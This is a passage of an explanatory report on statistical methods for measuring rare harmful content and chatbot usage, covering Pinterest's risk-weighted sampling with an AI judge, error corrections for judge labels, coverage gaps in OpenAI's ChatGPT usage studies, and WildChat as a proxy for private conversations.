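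A judge model then labels the sampled Pins. It receives the images or video frames, the text, the policy and a prompt that policy specialists have reviewed, and it returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The risk score affects only which Pins the judge labels.

### Undoing the oversampling

Two standard estimators correct for unequal selection. Both divide each sampled item's value by its inclusion probability. The *Horvitz–Thompson* estimator, published in 1952, then divides by the known total. For Pinterest this is the number of views in the logs:

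θ̂(HT) = Σ (C·Y/π) / total views

The *Hájek* estimator replaces the known total with an estimate from the same sample:

θ̂(Hájek) = Σ (C·Y/π) / Σ (C/π)

Suppose the sampled weights happen to imply 1.01 million views when the true total is 1 million. If every view were a violation, Horvitz–Thompson would give a rate of 101%, while Hájek would give exactly 100% because the same chance error appears in its numerator and denominator. *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) lists a nearly constant outcome among the cases that favour Hájek, while Horvitz–Thompson tends to do better when the outcome is proportional to the probability of selection. In a test on financial data, *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) found that Horvitz–Thompson had about twice the average error of Hájek but more reliable intervals. In one market, the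 95% intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time for Horvitz–Thompson and 84.9% for Hájek. The choice matters less for a rare violation, since a 1% error in the denominator changes the estimate by only 1% of its value.

Pinterest's main formula is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio, a close relative of Hájek's formula that uses p, a Pin's share of all the sampling weights, in place of π. Strictly, the ratio assumes that the same Pin can be drawn twice. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a related Pinterest system, describes this ratio as the standard approximation when each item's chance of selection is small. With Pinterest's settings, C also cancels out of C/p, so each sampled Pin counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). A violation with a risk score of 0.01 has the same effect on the estimate as 80 violations with a score of 0.8.

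For the interval, the analyst computes a residual for each of the m sampled Pins, e = C(Y − θ̂)/p, and then

Var(θ̂) ≈ Σ (e − ē)² / ( m(m − 1) X̂² )

where ē is the mean residual and X̂ is the average of C/p, which estimates total views. The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96√Var(θ̂). The same sample can give a rate for each country or part of the app, provided that Pinterest has stored how many of each Pin's views came from there.

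### One violation that counts for 990 views

On a hypothetical day, Pinterest gets 1 million views, each of a different Pin. The risk models mark 10,000 views as high-risk, and 20% of these are violations. Violations make up 0.02% of the other 990,000 views. The total is 2,000 + 198 = 2,198 violating views, a prevalence of 0.22%. A reviewer draws 1,000 views at random from each group.

| | High-risk | Other |
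|---|---|---|
| Views | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each sampled view | 10 | 990 |
| Expected violations in the sample | 200 | 0.2 |
| Estimated violating views | 2,000 | 198 |

The raw rate in the sample is about 200 in 2,000, or 10%. The weighted rate is 2,198 in 1 million, or 0.22%, which is correct on average.

However, the 0.2 violations from the low-risk group is an average across samples. About 82% of samples would contain none from that group, and with 200 high-risk violations they would give an estimate of 0.20%. About 16% would contain one, which represents 990 views and raises the estimate to 0.30%. A second would raise it to 0.40%. The low-risk group therefore accounts for about 93% of the estimate's variance, although it supplies almost none of the violations in the sample.

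The interval is also unstable. The paper's formula gives 0.17% to 0.23% if the sample contains no low-risk violation, and about 0.1% to 0.5% if it contains one. The narrower interval is more misleading because, by the rule of three, finding no violations in 1,000 low-risk views is still consistent with a rate of 0.3% in that group, which would put the overall prevalence near 0.5%. Dobi and colleagues also compute intervals by repeatedly resampling the day's draws, but resampling cannot produce a low-risk violation if the sample has none.

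Even so, the design is much more precise than simple random sampling. Its standard error is 0.046 percentage points, against 0.105 for 2,000 simple random draws, which would contain only about four violations. Simple random sampling would need more than 10,000 draws to match the design's precision. Neyman's rule, the usual way to divide draws between groups, makes each group's share proportional to its size times its standard deviation. Here it would assign about 440 draws to the high-risk group and 1,560 to the other, and reduce the standard error to 0.040 percentage points.

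Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, propose limiting the weights by raising very small inclusion probabilities to a minimum before computing the estimate. If each low-risk violation counted for 500 views instead of 990, the average estimate would fall to 0.21%, slightly too low, but the typical error would shrink from 0.046 to about 0.027 points. Drawing more low-risk items also limits the weights. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports. It took 25 validation cases from the model's low-probability group because with 15, one mislabelled case would have had a weight above 300.

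Pinterest flags days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. When an alert fires, Pinterest reruns the judge on the same Pins and sends the most influential violations to specialists. These checks catch false alarms but not violations that the judge missed, so a misleading fall in the rate is harder to detect than a misleading rise.

### When the judge model is wrong

The example so far assumes perfect labels. Let r be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of violations it flags, and f its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items it flags. (Its *specificity* is 1 − f.) The measured prevalence is then

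θ(measured) = rθ + f(1 − θ)

With r = 90% and f = 1%, the day's 0.22% becomes 0.9 × 0.22% + 1% × 99.78%, or about 1.2%. False alarms make up more than four-fifths of that figure.

A reviewer who checked the flagged items without using the weights would not notice how much false positives inflate the estimate. The sample would contain about 198 flagged views, of which 180 would be true violations, so the judge would appear to be right 91% of the time. But 10 of the 18 false positives would come from the low-risk group, and each would count as 990 views in the estimate. Missed violations distort the estimate much less, since a judge that misses 10% of violations can lower it by at most 10%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

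If r and f are known, solving the equation for θ removes the bias:

θ = (θ(measured) − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models. In the example, the correction gives (1.196% − 1%) / 0.89, or 0.22%. But r and f are estimates. An estimate of 0.8% for f would give a corrected prevalence of 0.44%, twice the true value, and an estimate of 1.2% would give one slightly below zero. To estimate f to within 0.05 percentage points at 95% confidence, humans would have to check about 150,000 harmless items.

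The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes such a batch, in which the measured rate of zero shows almost nothing about the true rate because the judge has low sensitivity. Reusing r and f from another setting is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge's r − f on biology questions was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores can reverse their order. A platform faces the same problem if it applies last year's error rates, or those for another policy, to today's sample.

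The first version of Dobi and colleagues' paper described the correction in a short paragraph, but a later revision analyses label error at length and explains why r and f must come from a validation sample drawn with the same probabilities as the main one. If the judge makes more mistakes on widely viewed Pins, an unweighted validation sample will give the wrong error rates. Pinterest still publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between judge and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. The second condition is necessary because f could rise from zero to just under a tenth of the measured prevalence without meeting the first. That would look like a rise of about 11% in violations, and the metric is meant to detect changes of 5% to 6.5%.

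### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's average error without estimating r and f separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's rate on a large sample and subtract the average difference between judge and human labels on a small one:

θ̂ = (judge's rate on N items) − (average of judge label − human label on n items)

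Suppose a judge with the error rates above flags 1.196% of 100,000 randomly drawn views. Humans and the judge both label another 5,000 views, of which the judge wrongly flags about 50 and misses one violation. The judge therefore overcounts violations by 49 in 5,000, or 0.98% of views. Subtracting this from 1.196% gives a corrected prevalence of about 0.22%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the human labels are correct and the 5,000 are a random sample from the same population. Its 95% interval is

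θ̂ ± 1.96 √( σ²(judge − human)/n + σ²(judge)/N )

where each σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Since N is much larger than n, the width depends mainly on how often the judge and the humans disagree.

*PPI++* (2023) refines the original method by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0 it ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it is the same as the original method. The table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the example, assuming a true prevalence of 0.22% and a judge that catches 90% of violations.

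| Method | Standard error if f = 1% | Standard error if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 human labels alone | 0.066 points | 0.066 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.164 | 0.031 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.146 | 0.029 |
| PPI++ | 0.061 | 0.028 |

With the weaker judge, adding 100,000 machine labels by either of the first two corrections makes the estimate less than half as precise as using the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this loss but improves precision very little. With the better judge, all three corrections improve precision as much as collecting roughly four to five times as many human labels would. So for rare content, reducing the judge's false-positive rate helps more than collecting more machine labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a similar limit on real data, where PPI++ helped only marginally because the model's preferences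 correlated weakly with those of humans.

The items that human checkers label can be sampled with unequal probabilities. Skalnes and Oberst give a version in which each difference between a human and a machine label is divided by that item's inclusion probability. A platform can therefore send more of the uncertain cases to humans, but the estimate then has the same unstable weights as before.

All these methods assume that human labels are correct. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) shows that people labelling medical images are more likely to miss positive cases when such cases are rare. If Pinterest's reviewers do the same, even a corrected prevalence estimate will be too low.

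### How Pinterest checks its labels

Before it launches a metric, Pinterest tests the judge on a *gold set* of Pins labelled by policy specialists. It also compares the prevalence estimated from the judge's labels with an estimate based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, humans label a random part of the daily sample, and Pinterest repeats the gold-set test as it updates the set.

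Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe two kinds of repeat test. One uses the newest Pins in the gold set to detect whether the judge is failing on new kinds of content. The other runs the same model and prompt on the same set of old Pins each time, so any change in the results points to a technical fault.

Dobi and colleagues report that the judge's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%, and conclude that it performs on par with human review. (F1 combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of flagged items that are true violations.) These figures are weak support for a prevalence estimate. In Tian and colleagues' results for adult content, the same two differences appear for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose false-positive rate was 20 percentage points above a single human reviewer's.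 Higher sensitivity offset the false alarms in the F1 score because about half of the gold set consists of violations. When violations are rare, the extra false alarms would far outweigh the gain in sensitivity and ruin the prevalence estimate.

The 20 points do not apply to ordinary traffic either, because the gold set deliberately contains many rare and borderline cases. The random part of the daily sample is a better source for f, but Pinterest does not publish the result. Newer models do better on Pinterest's gold sets. In one policy area, a majority vote of three model labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower than a single human's and a sensitivity 5.0 points lower. In another, its false-positive rate was 0.6 points higher and its sensitivity 0.4 points lower.

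Replacing human labels with an AI judge's can also shift a series of published figures when the content has not changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company is using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content and that its next reports will reflect this. Readers will be able to compare the old and new figures only if Meta labels some of the same content both ways.

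### Gains in efficiency and withheld rates

With the same labelling budget, sampling by risk scores as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three unnamed policy areas. It probably reduces the number of labels needed by a smaller factor. In the invented example, the share of violations rose about 46-fold, from 0.22% to 10%, but the sample was equivalent to a simple random sample only about five times its size.

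Dobi and colleagues' simulation shows how far oversampling can go. They created 300,000 artificial items and drew 10,000 at a time:

| Exponent γ on the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 (Pinterest's setting) | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but a handful of items with very large weights determined each estimate. When the simulation made the risk scores much less accurate, at γ = 1, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 63%. Poor risk scores therefore make the estimates less precise without biasing them, while the judge's errors bias them directly.

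The savings from the judge are larger. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut costs more than 10-fold and time about 15-fold compared with human review. Tian and colleagues report cuts of more than 30-fold in cost and 10-fold in time, compared with three human reviews per item. That baseline may explain the larger cost saving, but not the smaller time saving. Pinterest now measures harmful content daily rather than monthly or quarterly.

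Pinterest does not disclose the prevalence of violations of its sensitive policies or its judge's error rate for each policy. Xu and colleagues report rates of about 3.6% and 1.3% for two unnamed categories, but these may not be categories of harmful content, because the system also covers harmless topics such as recipes.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the judge labels views in area C as violations. There, 10,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 5% relative change from one week to the next. Under the paper's planning formula, that requires a daily relative margin of about 6.5%, and so at least 900 items labelled as violations in each daily sample, or 9% of the sample. If this is the same area C in which risk scores raised that share 10.8-fold, the judge labels at least 0.8% of all views there as violations, though nobody outside Pinterest can tell how many of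 those labels are false alarms.

### What an auditor would need

Pinterest stores the sampled Pins' identifiers, weights and views by segment, together with the judge's outputs and the versions of the model, prompt and policy. An auditor who wanted to recompute and check a day's figure would need the following for each Pin:

| Stored with the Pin | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Item identifier and a copy of the Pin as users saw it | Labelling it again, even if its owner has since edited or deleted it |
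| Views that day, in total and by segment | Computing a share of views, overall or for one country |
| Risk score, version of the risk model, and sampling weight | Checking the weight against the formula |
| Draw probability p, or inclusion probability π | Undoing the oversampling |
| Judge's label and reason, with model, prompt and policy versions | Finding out why the judge flagged it |
| Any human label, and the chance that the Pin went to human review | Estimating the judge's errors and correcting for them |

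For the day as a whole, the auditor also needs the settings ν, γ and ε, the sample size, the threshold τ, the sum of all weights and the total number of views. The auditor can reproduce the published rate from the views, draw probabilities and labels alone.

The stored records are not enough to show that Pinterest drew the sample as described. To rerun the reservoir sampling and obtain the same Pins, the auditor would need the list of all Pins viewed that day, their weights, and either the random numbers or the seed that generated them. Dobi and colleagues do not list these among the stored records, nor a copy of each Pin. Pinterest also deletes samples and labels after a set period, so an audit that begins after that could not recompute the figure.

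## Which conversations OpenAI's ChatGPT studies count

Studies of chatbot conversations usually have a narrower sampling frame than Pinterest, which can sample from every Pin viewed on a given day. Privacy choices and gaps in the logs exclude some conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written by economists and data scientists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, lists the rules that define its frame. When the paper was published in September 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The researchers used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages and concluded that roughly 70% of consumer use is unrelated to work.

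### What the frame leaves out

The main sample covers messages sent from 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 on the three consumer plans then available (Free, Plus and Pro). The first column below shows the exclusions listed in the paper. The second is a guess at how the excluded messages might differ from the rest, since the paper does not compare them.

| Left out | How the missing messages might differ |
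|---|---|
| Business, Enterprise and Education plans | More work and coursework |
| Users who opted out of having their messages train models | More confidential material |
| Users who gave an age under 18 | More homework |
| Deleted conversations | More that is embarrassing or sensitive |
| Deactivated or banned accounts | More that breaks OpenAI's rules |
| People using ChatGPT without logging in | More quick, one-off questions |

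OpenAI has allowed people to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, but the dataset includes logged-out messages only from March 2025. The study excludes all logged-out messages so that the months before and after that date are comparable.

Whether an omission causes coverage error depends on the claim. Leaving out the Enterprise plan doesn't affect the share of consumer use that is for work, but it matters if someone quotes that figure as the share for all ChatGPT use. Omitting banned accounts could badly distort estimates of how often people ask for help with fraud, though it hardly affects estimates of how popular recipes are. The question of whether deleted chats differ from the ones people keep also came up in the New York litigation over ChatGPT conversations.

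The sampling frame can also create an apparent trend. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. They suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and to the API, the interface through which other software calls OpenAI's models. Both are outside the frame, so programming with OpenAI's models could have risen sharply overall despite the fall. Deletions could also create an apparent trend. If OpenAI excluded deleted chats when it drew the sample, users had had more than a year to delete a chat from May 2024 but only weeks to delete one from June 2025.

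The age rule removes only users who gave an age under 18, so teenagers who gave no age or a false one could remain in the sample. OpenAI published separate figures on teenagers in October 2026, in its first report on their use. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that this figure is an average and that fewer than 2% used the chatbot for more than three hours without a break.

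### From conversations to messages

The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations, each with an equal chance of selection, and then picked one user message at random from each. The table they drew from was already a sample of the logs. Its sampling rate had changed over time, so they weighted the messages to match the total sent each day.

Those weights do not correct for conversation length. If every conversation has the same chance q of entering the sample, each message in a conversation of L messages has only a q/L chance. Suppose 90 conversations about recipes contain 4 messages each and 10 about relationships contain 40 each. Relationships then account for 400 of the 760 messages, or 53%, but only about 10% of the sampled messages. Weighting each sampled message by L would correct this.

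The paper presents its results as shares of messages, but without that correction they are closer to shares of conversations. This could affect one of its more surprising findings, that only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long conversations on these topics are, but if they were five times as long as others, 1.9% of conversations would contain 8.8% of messages.

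OpenAI changed the method in February 2026, when it began publishing regular usage statistics called Signals. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples uniformly over messages, so some shares differ from those in the 2025 paper. Trends are therefore best studied using only the Signals series, which goes back to July 2024. However, Signals cannot settle the question about relationships, because its public files combine that category with greetings and role play under "self-expression".

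Each month's Signals sample has 100,000 messages. OpenAI explains in the notes with the first release that the messages are again weighted to match each day's share of the month's traffic, with no weight above 1.5. At that sample size, a worldwide share of 25% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But if a US state sent 0.1% of the messages, its topic shares for 2025 would be based on about 1,200 messages, and the margin for a 25% share would be about 2.5 points.

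The set of conversations eligible for sampling has changed less than the sampling method. The latest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers data through September 2026 and includes a newer plan called Go. It still omits enterprise accounts and also omits the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. The age rule is less clear. According to the notes to the first release, the messages come from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which would exclude users who declared no age. The accompanying web page gives both that rule and the older one, which excludes only users who report being under 18.

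### Exact totals and estimated shares

The 2025 paper combines two kinds of figure in one table:

| Daily messages | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million |
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |

The totals are exact because OpenAI's systems count every message on the consumer plans. The systems do not record why someone sent a message, so the authors estimated the share of work-related messages from the sample and multiplied it by the total to get the number of work-related messages. All the figures are seven-day averages.

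If the sample was spread evenly over its 408 days, about 19,000 messages fell in the last week, and the 95% margin for the work share would be 0.6 percentage points, or about 17 million messages a day. A larger uncertainty comes from applying that share to the totals, which cover all the consumer plans, because the sample omits several groups of those plans' users. For example, if the omitted groups sent a fifth of the messages and 40% of those were for work, the true work share would be 29.8%, or 783 million messages a day, 67 million more than the published figure.

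The fall in the work share from 47% to 27% is much more certain than either figure. If the omitted fifth stayed the same size, its work share would have had to rise by an implausible 80 percentage points in a year to cancel the fall in the rest.

### How the authors checked the labels

An internal tool removed personal details from the sampled messages, which no researcher read. A language model, GPT-5-mini for most tasks, then assigned each message to a category. The model also received up to 10 earlier messages from the conversation, each cut to 5,000 characters. This context helps it classify a message such as "10 more", which might follow a request for things to do with teenagers.

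To test the labels, Chatterji and colleagues had staff label messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each call 30% of messages work-related, they would agree on 58% by chance. A kappa of 0.83 then corresponds to agreement on about 93% of messages. The main tests used 149 messages and three human labellers.

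| Task | Model against the humans' most common label | One human against another |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not work | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Whether the user was satisfied | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The comparison in the first three rows favours the model, which seems to do better than a person there. The model is compared with the most common of three human labels, which is less erratic than one person's label, so a fourth human would probably also have agreed with that label more often than the humans agreed with each other.

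The work label is good enough for the paper's main use of it, but the satisfaction label is too weak to support much, including the finding that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in July 2025. The paper also compares the satisfaction label with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 60,000 replies. After a thumbs-down, the model was about as likely to call the interaction good as bad.

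The test is too small to show how well the model labels rare topics. If the 1.9% rate held in WildChat, only about three of the 149 messages would concern relationships. The model also assigned the broader self-expression label less often than people did, which is another reason to treat the low published share with caution.

### Why a larger sample does not cure coverage error

Suppose that four fifths of all messages are in the frame and that 100 per million of these have some harmful property. In the excluded fifth, the rate is 300 per million. The true rate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300, or 140 per million. A random sample from the frame gives about 100, whatever its size:

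| Messages drawn from the frame | Expected cases | Typical 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 38 to 162 |
| 1 million | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 98 to 102 |

The larger samples estimate the wrong quantity more precisely, and only the smallest sample gives an interval wide enough to contain the true rate.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out a general formula for this kind of error after an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that for any dataset, random or not,

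sample average − population average = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that is in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. ρ is the correlation, also across the population, between the quantity and R, which is 1 for items in the dataset and 0 for all others.

The difference between the two averages equals the covariance of R and the quantity, divided by f. The covariance is their correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives the formula, which is exact however the data arose, provided that the recorded values are correct.

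In the example, suppose there are a billion messages and a reviewer reads all 800 million in the frame. Then f is 0.8 and the middle term is 0.5. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no property with a rate of 140 per million is about 0.0118. The error is −40 per million, so ρ must be about −0.0068. A correlation that small would not be visible on a chart, but it makes the estimate 29% too low.

If the reviewer instead draws 1 million messages at random from the frame, f falls to 0.001 and the middle term rises to 31.6. The average ρ shrinks to about −0.0001, and the product is again −40 per million.

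Meng's formula also shows how large a simple random sample from the whole population would be equally accurate:

n ≈ f / ( (1 − f) ρ² )

The 800 million messages the reviewer read give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 87,500 would. A 5% random sample of the full billion, or 50 million messages, would be far more accurate.

Meng applied the method to a large survey of American voters before the 2016 presidential election. The correlation between responding and reporting support for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

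A random sample keeps ρ close to zero, typically within about 1/√N for a population of N. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows, which leads to the paradox Meng sums up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If the population is ten times as large but ρ and the 1% response rate stay the same, the error doesn't change. The sample is ten times as large, though, so the usual confidence interval is about a third as wide and more likely to miss the true value.

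The formula cannot give the size of the error in OpenAI's study, because nobody has published ρ for any of its results. It does show that having 1.1 million conversations is weak evidence that a rare-event rate is accurate.

### Heavy users and the design effect

The 1.1 million conversations were drawn from a user base of hundreds of millions, which means few users can have contributed more than one or two. In other samples, a few heavy users may supply much of the data, and messages from one person tend to be alike, as do replies from one conversation.

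The *design effect* is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If each user contributes m messages,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one user's messages are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than messages from different users, and 1 if they are all the same on the property being measured. The *effective sample size* is the number of messages divided by the design effect.

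If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, a sample of 10,000 messages from 100 users, with 100 messages each, has a design effect of 10.9 and an effective size of about 920. If each message came from a different user, the design effect would be 1 and the effective size would be the full 10,000.

Chatterji and colleagues also used two samples in which clustering matters more. To compare occupations and levels of education, they matched about 130,000 users with public information about their jobs. One sample from this group has 1.58 million messages, or about 12 per user. With an ICC of 0.1, its design effect would be 2.1 if all users contributed equally. But each user's share of the sample is proportional to the number of messages they sent. When clusters differ in size, an analyst replaces m with Σm²/Σm, which gives large clusters more influence. If a tenth of the users supplied half of the messages,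 the design effect would be 4.3 and the effective sample size about 370,000.

The other sample takes at most six messages from each user, so its design effect is at most 1.5 at the same ICC. A person who sends 1,000 messages a month counts no more in this sample than one who sends six. It therefore suits claims about what typical users do, while the first sample suits claims about what ChatGPT is mostly doing.

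Neither sample removes the coverage problem. Only about 40,000 of the 130,000 users had a usable occupation in the public data, and this group may not represent all users, according to the paper. People with public job histories probably include a higher share of professionals than the whole user base.

### Rates per user and per message

The choice between users and messages matters most for behaviour that is rare and concentrated. The rates for psychosis and mania given earlier belong to a set of estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025 for three kinds of mental-health concern:

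| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns are linked by the number of messages people send:

share of users = share of messages × messages per user / flagged messages per flagged user

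At July 2025 volumes, the average user sent about 26 messages a week. If the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania had each come from a different person, 0.26% of users would have sent one. The published share of users is 0.07%, so each of them sent an average of about 3.7 such messages that week. This estimate is rough because the 0.01% is rounded. A true value between 0.005% and 0.015% would give 1.8 to 5.5 messages.

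The same division does not work for suicide because part of the difference between the two figures comes from their definitions. The user figure (0.15%) covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three rows also cannot be added together, since one user may appear in several.

The share of users who show signs of psychosis also depends on the length of the period, because these users may be the same people every week or different ones. If the same people used ChatGPT throughout a four-week period, the share could be anywhere from 0.07% (the same users show signs each week) to 0.28% (different users each week). The share of messages would stay at 0.01% in either case.

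Counting by user also magnifies the effect of false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 messages, and one flag is enough to count a user. The errors would make up about a tenth of the 0.01% of messages flagged. But if each user sends 26 messages, about 0.026% of users would be counted wrongly, which is more than a third of the 0.07% of users counted.

Labelling single messages can also miss cases. In a later post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI noted that signs of risk may be subtle and spread across several messages. To find such cases, a reviewer has to sample and read whole conversations, even if the published rate is per user.

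Journalists usually convert the shares into numbers of people. Platformer multiplied 0.07% by 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania. This conveys the scale fairly, but it assumes that the rate holds across all users. OpenAI's post gives no sample size, margin of error or list of exclusions for these estimates. If the sampling frame resembled the usage paper's, it omitted teenagers and deleted chats, where the rate could be higher or lower. One person can also have two accounts, so the number of accounts is not exactly the number of people.

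The Signals releases have no mental health category, so they do not update these estimates. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, June 2026) argued that the public and clinicians still knew little about these effects, and largely blamed deliberate secrecy by the companies.

### What outsiders can check

Chatterji and colleagues published the classifier prompts for every task except user satisfaction, along with the model's labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages. Outsiders can test the classifiers by relabeling some of those messages and counting the disagreements. The Signals percentages are free to download and reuse, but OpenAI adds a little random noise to them so that nobody can infer whether a particular message was in the data.

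The paper's conclusion gives the share of "expressing" messages as 1%, but the rest of the paper gives 11%, which makes the three shares add up to 100%. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, refers to 1.5 million conversations, although the main sample has 1.1 million. The larger number may come from the 1.58 million messages in the occupation study.

Nobody outside OpenAI can trace a published percentage to the messages behind it. OpenAI (2026) states that Signals never releases message text or information about individual conversations. An outsider therefore cannot confirm that the sample was random, that the exclusions worked as described, or that the model labelled any private message correctly. The researchers never read the messages either, so they could not have noticed if, for example, the model mistook nurses' questions about their patients for questions about the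 nurses' own health.

OpenAI could resolve some of these doubts without revealing what anyone wrote. It could publish the number of messages each exclusion removed and compare the included and excluded messages by length, country, plan and time of day. Schouten and colleagues similarly compared respondents and nonrespondents to the Dutch survey.

The counts alone would be enough to bound the coverage error. If the exclusions removed a fifth of consumer messages, the true work share in June 2025 would be between 22%, if none of the missing messages were for work, and 42%, if all of them were. Even the upper limit is below the 47% measured a year earlier. For a property found in 100 per million of the included messages, the limits would be 80 and 200,080 per million. Estimating a rate that low requires at least some data from the excluded fifth.

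## Testing whether public chats can stand in for private traffic

Outside evaluators can't sample conversations from ChatGPT's logs. They also can't verify the rates that companies publish, as *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) points out in a study of how people write stories with chatbots. Many therefore study public conversations instead. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat, the collection on which Chatterji and colleagues tested their labels, probably the best public dataset. A failure rate measured on WildChat is informative about ordinary use only if it is close to the rate in private traffic. Only a company that holds private traffic can test whether the two are close, as OpenAI did in June 2026.

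### How researchers collected WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users needed no account, but they first had to accept terms on the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second window that their conversations might be published. The public release contains 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, collected between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each IP address with a code, so readers can link conversations from the same address without seeing it.

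The offer attracted an unusual mix of users and requests. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a free service without a login may have drawn people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. Zhao and colleagues expected many coding questions because Hugging Face's visitors tend to work in IT, but a classifier run on a small sample put only 6.7% of conversations under coding and 61.9% under creative writing and other assistance. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a distinct cluster of people asking for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

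WildChat could contain too much of one kind of sensitive conversation and too little of another. Anonymity may attract users who want to say things they would avoid saying elsewhere, and at least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages, mostly for sexual content. But people who have just agreed to have their chats published may avoid discussing their health or their marriage.

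OpenAI's check used the original WildChat release. A newer one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes later models such as GPT-4o and o1, but it isn't clearly a better proxy for private traffic. The public version contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), so it omits some of what a safety study would want to measure. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of activity in the later months that did not look like conversation, and used only the data from before September 2024. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) notes that nearly 95% of users in the newer release had only one conversation, which makes it a poor source on how people's use changes over time.

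### Deployment simulation

The replies stored in WildChat show only how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved. To learn about a newer model, an evaluator can reuse the users' side of the conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls the method *deployment simulation*. It works as follows:

1. Draw a user message at random from real conversations, and keep everything up to and including that message.
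2. Delete the old model's reply and whatever came after it.
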